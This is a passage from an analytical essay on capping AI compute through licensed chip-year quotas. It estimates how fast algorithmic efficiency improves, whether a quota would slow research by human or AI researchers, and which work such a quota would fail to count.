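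Saved quotas should stay in the regulator's ledger until the holder needs them, because the regulator can freeze a ledger entry if a laboratory breaks the rules but can't freeze a license already stored on a chip.

A hospital should be able to transfer unused computing to another hospital without a long application, but the regulator may want to require approval for any transfer from medical use to AI research. This rule would lower the price the hospital could get for its unused computing and make the market less efficient. That seems acceptable if it matters what the computing is used for.

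A holder may need more computing immediately in an emergency, such as when a hospital network has to analyze a new disease or a security company has to find the flaw behind a cyberattack. If the regulator reserved 2 percent of the cap for emergencies, it could give out 2,400 chip-years, enough to run about 29,000 chips for a month. It should publish each grant afterward, since governments could otherwise describe ordinary research as an emergency.

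An emergency can also require a lower limit. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days, and either the United States or China could then block its renewal. A large fleet could do another 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, so a similar power over quotas would be most useful if it took effect before holders received their next licenses.

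### Who gains from the rules?

At $5,000 per chip-year, the laboratory's free quota of 80,000 chip-years would be worth $400 million a year, and a rival founded after the base year would have to buy its quota. An auction would give that value to the government, and Plan A would pass it on to citizens. Established companies therefore have a strong reason to support a cap with free quotas and oppose one with an auction.

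They would also lobby over the details. In Bornstein and Bedi's allocation formula, the regulator can adjust each company's share, for example to keep it from moving abroad or to penalize it for acting as a monopoly. If a similar adjustment raised the laboratory's quota by 5 percent, it would gain 4,000 chip-years worth $20 million, far more than it would need to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. A published formula with few exceptions would leave less to lobby over.

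A rich company might also buy permits to keep them from its competitors. It could buy all of a startup's permits, covering 1,000 chip-years, for $5 million, even if it had no spare chips to use them on. The regulator could limit the share of permits that one company may hold and cancel unused ones. It would have to check subsidiaries and cloud rentals to find out what each company controlled.

States would face the same conflict over their own shares. Quotas based on past use would preserve the leader's advantage, and equal shares would remove it. States would also have to agree on how fast each quota grows, because different growth rates could make equal quotas very unequal. *Introducing Plan A* gives an economic example in which the United States grows by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, leaving the American economy about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Two quotas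 that began equal and grew at those rates would differ by the same factor.

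## How much more does a fixed quota buy as algorithms improve?

The laboratory in the allocation example has a quota of 80,000 chip-years, or about 10²⁷ operations a year. Even if that quota never changes, the laboratory can do more with it every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute takes this into account:

**effective compute = operations × g^t**

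Here *t* is the number of years since a base year, and *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. If *g* is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train this year takes 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. In two years, the laboratory's 10²⁷ operations will achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁷ today.

To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to divide the quota by *g* every year. The last two columns of this table show what the quota would then be after two years.

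| Yearly gain (*g*) | Time for a fixed quota to double in worth | Worth after two years | Quota that keeps effective compute level | The laboratory's chip-years at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 4 times | 25 percent | 20,000 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 times | 11 percent | 8,900 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 36 times | 3 percent | 2,200 |
| 16 | 3 months | 256 times | 0.4 percent | 310 |
| 60 | 2 months | 3,600 times | 0.03 percent | 22 |

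Better algorithms quickly offset a modest cut. The total cap in the example was 20 percent below present use, and if *g* is 3, algorithmic gains make up for that in less than two and a half months. Approval by purpose cut the laboratory's research computing by 75 percent, which would take 15 months to offset if *g* is 3, or nine if *g* is 6. Under Plan A, where the total cap doubles every year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year even if *g* were only 3.

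### Three times a year, or sixty?

An early and influential estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. According to the paper, this figure may be far too low because it leaves out the progress that first makes a new ability possible.

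For language models, the standard estimate has been that better algorithms make a fixed quota go about 3 times as far each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the 2024 paper's researchers, gives an updated range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. It also acknowledges, as a serious weakness, that the statistical model treated every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given time.

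Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 times a year by another method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. For this they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so the differences in their scores show what extra computing buys. In their equation, a model's score is

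**score = k × log(training operations) + b**

where *k* measures what extra computing buys and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Averaged over the three generations, *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with computing alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times as many operations.

The estimated yearly gain depends heavily on *k*. The LLaMA 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of about 4x per year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give a *k* of 0.12 and a gain of about 20x. These estimates rest on only twelve models, which is limited evidence for a regulation. Including the statistical uncertainty, the yearly gain ranges from 1x, or no progress, to 50x.

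The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimates how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less training. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks how the record for the fewest training operations fell at each level of capability. Across levels, the median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

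Some of this fall occurs because the first model to reach a given level used compute wastefully. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the example of Grok 3, which set the starting record at one level. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, a gap too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. But when the author removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall guess is 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

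### Why the estimates disagree

Catching up is easier than leading because a developer who follows can copy published methods and use an existing model to generate training material for a smaller one. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such material, while MIRI included them. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate also left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Epoch AI guesses that efficiency across all training improves about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

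The gain at the frontier is the relevant figure for a leading laboratory's quota, but catch-up matters more for holders whom a scheme exempts. A group of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues would exempt, does about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take this group about 500 years. If catch-up cut the operations needed by a factor of 16 each year, the same capability would take about 3.9 × 10²³ operations after two years, which the exempt chips could do in less than two years. An exemption that is harmless when the treaty begins might therefore have to shrink sooner than any laboratory's quota.

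The estimated rate of improvement also depends on how it is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Tests of knowledge and reasoning can give higher figures, partly because developers may train for the tests.

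Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's best-known public collection of text. Over the period, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, the lowest of the recent estimates. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ run, so the experiment would have missed any gain that appears only in bigger models.

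The two gains also don't multiply. If they did, the total gain over six years would be about 44 times, but the yearly rate implies about 15 times. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same thing when they combined several improvements to language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7 times, but they measured 7.9 times. A regulator who multiplied together the gains from every improvement that laboratories announced would greatly overestimate *g*.

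### Gains that need large training runs

Most estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of operations in a small run as in a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for savings that vary with the size of the run, but judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this effect directly and came to the opposite conclusion.

Researchers trained small LSTMs, a design common in language processing before 2017, and small Transformers, the design that replaced it and underlies today's chatbots. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as many to reach a higher level. When the researchers extrapolated these results to about 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the Transformer's advantage grew to a factor of several hundred.

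Identified algorithmic improvements can account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to Transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The other improvements tested saved little, and about the same proportion at every scale.

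This changes what *g* means. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in using more computing each year. The series seems to become 63 percent more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as a plain Transformer. The apparent progress comes entirely from larger runs, so if a quota stopped the runs from growing, the apparent 63 percent annual gain would disappear.

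But a quota doesn't stop these gains at once. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses a tenth of the laboratory's annual quota. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the computation used to train notable models. At that rate, the laboratory could enlarge its biggest run for about 20 months before the run took up the whole quota. Larger runs would leave less of the quota for customers and experiments, so the laboratory would probably stop sooner. A limit on the size of each run would restrict these gains from the first day, which is one reason to combine it with a quota.

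The evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale has weaknesses. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation to large runs heroic. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that most innovations depend partly on scale.

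Better data might favor a laboratory under a tight quota. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that careful selection helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has less room for useless material. Selection has limits, though, since most newer collections draw on the same stock of web pages.

A quota that held down the size of training runs would probably lower *g*, but nobody can say by how much. The rate of 1.57 times a year from the small experiments is a rough estimate of the *g* that might remain. At that rate, a fixed quota would still double in value about every 18 months, not counting any gains from post-training.

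### What a threshold misses and a meter counts

Ansari lists four techniques that could bring a model past a legal threshold's intended limit without a single run that exceeds it:

- fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model
- distillation and similar methods, in which a model learns from a more capable one
- expansion, in which developers enlarge a model after training it below the threshold
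- longer reasoning, which uses more computing each time the model answers

All four use operations, which meters count if the work runs on metered chips. Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. If a teacher took 10²⁶ operations, a student at that ratio would take 3 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The meters would record 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations for the pair.

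Distillation still uses little of a quota when its operations are counted. Ten more students would add only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the laboratory's account. If somebody else trained the teacher, or the laboratory trained it before the quota began, the account would include only the operations used for the students. But distillation can't give a developer abilities that no larger model has yet reached. It lets the developer spread today's best abilities across many smaller models, and does less to advance the frontier.

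Longer reasoning moves computing from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one beats the older with a tenth of the training compute. It also takes more computing to run, because it writes much longer answers, and a training threshold would not count that extra computing.

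How much of the saving a quota would recover depends on how often people use the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. Suppose the laboratory uses it to get from a run of 10²⁶ operations what would otherwise take 10²⁷, which saves 9 × 10²⁶. If an ordinary answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, the figure Bornstein and Bedi use, and a reasoned one takes ten times as many, the laboratory will have spent the whole saving after 125 billion answers. A chatbot that handles 2.5 billion prompts a day would get there in 50 days. A research department whose agents request 100 million answers a day would take almost three and a half years. (This ignores the extra cost of running the larger model.)

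The computation needed to produce an answer of a given quality is also falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical essay from February 2026, accepts an estimate that it falls by a factor of about 3 each year and attributes most of the decline to distillation. If the trend continued, a quota of 10,000 chip-years for automated research could support nine times as many agents of today's quality after two years.

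The essay expresses much more doubt about gains in training. It estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have made training perhaps 10 times more efficient in total. It distinguishes these from engineering that makes the same operations run faster, such as FlashAttention, which tripled the speed of some training setups. Such engineering would make a quota counted in clock cycles go further, but not a quota counted in operations.

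### A quota that shrinks every year

A regulator could try to cancel the gains by dividing each quota by *g* every year. But if the regulator assumes *g* is 3 when it is actually 6, the laboratory has four times its original effective compute after two years, and in the reverse case it has a quarter. The error in this example doubles every year, and the published estimates of *g* differ by much more than a factor of two.

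The laboratories can best measure *g* because they know their own methods and keep records of their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues name the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories as one of the biggest unknowns and ask companies to publish it. A shrinking quota would give companies a strong reason to report a low number. If the laboratory in the example persuaded the regulator that *g* was 3 rather than 6, it would keep 8,900 chip-years after two years instead of 2,200.

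Outsiders could test released models instead. Most estimates of algorithmic progress lack reliable figures for training compute, which a licensing scheme could supply through logs like those in flexHEG. The results would still come late. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. A laboratory may also use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it. If the estimate is six months late and *g* is 6, the laboratory has almost two and a half times the effective compute the regulator intended.

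The regulator could also have a team train a standard model every year with the best public methods and count the operations. Training a small model would take little computing, but the test might miss an improvement that works only at scale. A test at 10²⁶ operations would take as much computing as a tenth of the laboratory's quota. Neither test would reveal methods that companies keep secret.

Cutting the quota to offset an efficiency gain can also overshoot, because a new method may help smaller runs less. Suppose a method makes a run of 10²⁶ operations nine times as efficient, but a run one-ninth that size only four times as efficient. If the regulator divides the quota by nine and the laboratory's biggest run shrinks in proportion, that run's effective compute falls to four-ninths of its original level.

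Existing law offers little guidance. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act allows officials to update its threshold but has no formula for doing so. The proposal to raise that threshold to 10²⁶ operations follows the growth in training runs, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If *g* has been 3, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026.

### The hospital's scans still take 200 chip-years

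A shrinking quota is hardest on holders who gain nothing from the new algorithms. The hospital may run the same scanning software for years, with each scan taking as many operations as before. At *g* = 3, its 200 chip-years would fall to 22 after two years. A university that simulates the climate or protein folding on the same chips would have the same problem, since a better way to train chatbots doesn't speed up its simulations.

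The regulator could exempt the hospital from the falling quota with little effect on the total, but it soon couldn't exempt every similar user. Over two years, the total cap in the example would fall from 120,000 chip-years to about 13,300, while the cloud provider, the university and the hospital together use 50,000. Some of the cloud provider's customers run AI and could manage with fewer operations as their models improved, but the regulator would have to find out which. A separate rate of decline for each kind of work would be fairer, but it would give the laboratory a reason to misreport its experiments as climate science.

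Trading permits wouldn't solve this, because AI companies can pay more for a permit as better algorithms make each operation more valuable to them. The hospital would have to compete with them for a supply that shrinks every year.

Work on older chips without meters would also take up a growing share of the cap. If it stayed at 10,000 chip-years, it would use a twelfth of the cap in the first year and three-quarters two years later. If *g* were 6, the cap would by then be 3,300 chip-years, less than the 10,000 used by the unmetered chips alone.

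The idle chips are also a danger. At the start, the laboratory uses 80,000 of its 100,000 chips, so it could increase its computing by a quarter if it bypassed the licenses. Two years later, at *g* = 3, it could increase its computing elevenfold. As the quota becomes stricter, a holder gains more by breaking it, so the scheme depends more on the locks.

A gentler schedule avoids some of this. The governments could agree in advance to cut the total cap by, say, 30 percent a year, so nobody would need to measure progress and holders could plan. At *g* = 3, effective compute would still slightly more than double every year, instead of tripling. Without an exemption, the hospital would have 98 chip-years after two years, still less than half of what it needs.

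## Would a quota slow the search for better algorithms?

The schedules for shrinking a quota use a value of *g*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that doesn't depend on the quota. But researchers use the chips covered by the quota to search for better algorithms, so a tight quota might lower *g*. If it did, the regulator could cut quotas more slowly, which would spare the hospital and the university.

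It is disputed whether a quota would slow the search. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that more computing lets researchers run more experiments to check their ideas. On one view, a quota would therefore slow progress, because nobody can tell without testing which of a hundred plausible changes to a training method will work, and a laboratory with less computing tests fewer ideas and finds fewer good ones. The opposing view is that better researchers, or more of them, need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn more from small models. If AI systems can serve as such researchers in large numbers, they could make up for much of the missing computing.

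The dispute grew out of a different question about whether AI systems could improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. They assume a fixed stock of chips to isolate the effect of software. A fixed quota would create much the same situation by law, so most of their evidence applies here too.

### Research made from compute and labor

Economists describe research as something a laboratory produces from two inputs, compute and research labor. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula is

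**research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and additional researchers are useless without it. The higher σ is, the more easily labor can replace compute. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labor.)

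The next table holds compute at 1, as a fixed quota would, and adds labor.

| Labor | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, a laboratory that multiplies its research labor by 100 only doubles its output, and further hiring cannot raise it beyond that. At σ = 2, the same increase in labor multiplies output by 30. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

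Even if compute is a bottleneck in the economist's sense, the ceiling it puts on the speed of software progress can be too high to help a government that wants to slow research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argues against a hard limit, considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster than it is now. (With equal weights, the formula above gives 32.)

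Doubling research output also usually brings less than twice the progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Each improvement also tends to make the next one harder to find.

### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what laboratories bought. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the laboratory will use about three times as much compute per researcher if σ is 0.5, and about 380 times as much if σ is 2.58.

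The study used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. A second model gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

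The models disagree because the baseline model measures the compute input in operations, while the second measures it in near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the laboratory's main training run. Suppose that an operation becomes ten times cheaper, the main training run grows to use a hundred times as many operations, and wages stay the same. A near-frontier experiment then becomes ten times more expensive. Suppose also that the laboratory spends a larger share of its research budget on compute. Under the baseline model, the laboratory bought so much more compute when the price fell that it must be able to replace researchers with compute. Under the second model, its spending share rose even though experiments became more expensive, which implies that it can't do without them. Prices and spending in the data moved in roughly this way.

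Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the second model, even though the model is meant to estimate the effect of that number. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline model is also doubtful, because adding the size of the main training run to the calculation shouldn't change the answer if the model is right, yet it changes the answer completely.

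Whitfill and Wu's baseline result also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe all their variants as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means the gains from extra labor would eventually reach a ceiling. With equal weights on labor and compute, that ceiling would be around 300 times the starting level, too high to be much of a restraint. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

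Even the second model, which is the most favorable to a compute bottleneck, doesn't guarantee that a quota slows discovery. Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁶ operations for its main run and 4 × 10²⁶ for experiments, enough for four tests at full size. A regulator then cuts its total compute to a quarter. If the laboratory also shrinks its main run to a quarter, it can still run four tests at the new full size, and its researchers will discover methods for these smaller AI models as fast as before. The quota slows them only if the laboratory keeps its main run at the original size.

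Better evidence would probably require deliberate experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A laboratory could do either now. A license issuer could also gather evidence by varying quotas slightly at random, though holders given smaller quotas would surely object.

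### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined more directly how much computing researchers had used to develop methods that are now standard. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware used.

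Some of the innovations took very few operations to develop. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could repeat all of the paper's experiments in about 28 hours. The experiments for FlashAttention took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number because they did mathematically identical work more efficiently and needed no long training run to show that they gave the same result.

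Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps. A cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He names on-chip metering as one way to enforce such a cap, so his study is an unusually direct test of a quota's effect.

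Barnett's list probably makes quotas look less effective than they would be, for several reasons he gives himself. The papers report successful experiments but not the failures that came before them, and they often omit later tests of whether a method still helps in a much larger model. The list also contains nothing that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret, and nothing from post-training. However, researchers with a tight computing budget would have used it more carefully, stopping weak experiments early and choosing questions that small models could answer.

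Among innovations that took a significant number of operations to develop, the number of operations also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations. A research quota of 10,000 chip-years, the amount left to the example laboratory under approval by purpose, is about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations a year. That would be enough for roughly three million projects the size of the Transformer paper, but only 126 at the 2028 median. If one project in 20 succeeds, those 126 would produce about six successes a year. Barnett agrees that caps near the 2028 level might slow progress. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers chose to use while it was plentiful, and they may have needed less.

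OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimated how the company used its rented computing in 2024. Press reports, based on documents shown to investors, gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean about $2 billion of research spending in 2024 alone, which brought training and research together to $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, accounted for only about a tenth of that.

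Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before selling shares. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

The 90 percent includes experiments on algorithms, but also the production of artificial training data and work on models that the companies never released. The figures also measure dollars, not operations, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If experiments ran at 20 percent of peak and final runs at 40 percent, 90 percent of the spending would account for about 82 percent of the operations. A meter that counted clock cycles would still record 90 percent. OpenAI has since committed to spending about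 $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the proportions may have changed.

Still, companies spent most of the money on exploratory computing when they could have bought more researchers or bigger final runs, which is good evidence that they find it valuable. We can infer little from this about how much discovery they would lose without it, because a laboratory may run 100 experiments when it could have learned nearly as much from the best 20.

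### Researchers who need chips themselves

So far the researchers have been people, so a quota on chip operations limits their experiments but not the number of researchers. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the same quota limits both their experiments and the amount of labor available.

Coding agents are starting to use a noticeable part of the compute that goes into research. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents at the company rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At $2 an hour for an H100, $600 would keep 12 or 13 chips running all day, though the true number is lower if OpenAI values the work at the prices it charges customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute going to internal coding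 agents grew 100-fold in six months, but they found no data from any laboratory on how large that share is.

An example shows what this does to a quota. Suppose an AI researcher takes 1,000 steps a day, each using 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, ten times the figure Bornstein and Bedi use for an ordinary answer. A chip at 40 percent of its peak could then run about four such researchers. Under approval by purpose, the laboratory's research computing falls from 40,000 chip-years to 10,000. If a fifth of it runs AI researchers and the rest runs experiments, the laboratory goes from about 32,000 AI researchers to 8,000, and from 4 × 10²⁶ operations of experiments to 10²⁶. (The split is invented, but AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected a leading company to use 5 to 10 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 percent on their experiments, which is a similar ratio.)

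The next table puts these amounts into the formula, with everything before the cut set to 1.

| Case | Experiments | Researchers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the cut, human researchers | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| After the cut, AI researchers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI researchers, with both inputs four times as efficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
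| AI researchers 100 times as efficient, experiments no cheaper | 0.25 | 25 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

A laboratory with human researchers keeps 40 to 56 percent of its output after losing three-quarters of its experiments, depending on σ. A laboratory with AI researchers keeps 25 percent whatever the value of σ, because the quota cuts researchers and experiments in the same proportion and neither can make up for the loss of the other. The disagreement over σ therefore doesn't affect estimates of a quota's immediate effect on an automated laboratory.

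The research output lost to the quota comes back as algorithms improve. A more efficient model lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If it also lets them get the same answer from smaller experiments, the limits on researchers and experiments loosen together, and a fourfold gain undoes the whole cut. But some experiments may not shrink, because a method may have to be tested in a run of a given size. The last row shows this case. At σ = 0.5, making the researchers 100 times as efficient brings the laboratory back to only half of its original output, and further gains can never raise it above that. At σ = 2, the same gain lets it do more than seven times as much research as before the quota.

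### Does each gain pay for the next?

A laboratory under a fixed quota can run more AI researchers next year only if this year's research makes them more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these efficiency gains to population growth, because they are the only way to get more automated researchers from a fixed stock of chips. Progress then accelerates if doubling the total research done so far makes AI researchers more than twice as efficient. If the gain is less than twofold, progress continues but slows down.

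Tadepalli estimates this return by dividing two growth rates. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at leading laboratories by about 2.4. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, so doubling research makes AI researchers about 2.1 times as efficient. His 95 percent range for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52, which covers both rapid acceleration and a marked slowdown.

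His second condition, in addition to efficiency, is that AI systems take over new kinds of research tasks quickly. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will hold up everything else. A thousand copies of a mediocre model may not replace one outstanding researcher, just as a thousand students may not. His estimate for this condition is 3.45, which meets it by a much wider margin. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability.

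If the return is exactly 1, an automated laboratory on a fixed quota would improve its algorithms at a steady rate. Suppose the full quota lets it make them 2.5 times as efficient each year. With a quarter of the quota it has a quarter of the research output, and if progress falls in proportion, the gain drops to about 26 percent a year. A fourfold improvement would then take six years instead of 18 months. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that a quarter of the output still brings half the progress, it would take three years. A return above 1 would shorten these times, because the laboratory would gradually speed up even on the smaller quota, and a return below 1 would lengthen them.

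These figures leave out experiments, as Tadepalli says of his own model. Adding them makes a quota look more effective. Ho and Whitfill set σ to 1 in the formula but gave compute two-thirds of the weight. Extra labor then counts for a third as much, so their estimate of the return falls by about two-thirds, to well below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by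 about 9 percent. The staff probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure even lower. But the gain per point appears to be increasing, so an average over more than a year could be lower than the current gain.

The most complete calculations suggest that algorithmic progress under a fixed quota would continue but gradually slow, at least with AI systems of the kind that existed in mid-2026. I would not base the case for a treaty on the difference between 9 and 15 percent, because both numbers come from very rough inputs.

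A quota could also shift research toward improvements that take little compute to test, producing a burst of progress followed by a stall. An engineer or AI system that makes a piece of chip software faster can confirm the gain in minutes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had made several such gains by itself, getting more output from the same hardware. Testing a new model design takes far more compute, so a laboratory short of compute would favor the software improvements.

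Easy improvements run out, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software already running at 50 percent of a chip's peak speed can at most double its speed. They also describe a model in which total cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts begin equal and AI eliminates one, the total falls by half and can fall no further. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think such agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. A regulator who watched *g* in the first year of a quota might see it hold up and conclude that the quota had failed, when the laboratory was using up the easy gains.

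### Work that a quota would miss

The most obvious gap in a quota is small experiments. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would exempt could run 5,000 projects the size of the Transformer paper in a year. Eight chips would have been enough for about half of Barnett's list. The exemption is therefore quite generous to researchers, even though it seems trivial next to a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory could also learn a lot from friendly university groups that each stayed below the exemption limit.

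Chips without meters add to this. In the earlier example they do 10,000 chip-years of work a year, as much as the laboratory's research quota, and old chips are good enough for small experiments. A quota that covered only the best-known developers would leave even more room. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing is probably outside frontier AI, so a laboratory might find plenty to rent unless its quota also counted rented computing.

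Human theorists use no metered operations when they read papers or work at a whiteboard, so a quota would not limit that work. Laboratories under a quota could hire more theorists, and their staff has already been more than doubling every year. An AI theorist taking 1,000 steps a day, however, would use about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year on thinking alone, over 70 times as many as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. As AI systems take over theoretical work, more of it would count against the quota.

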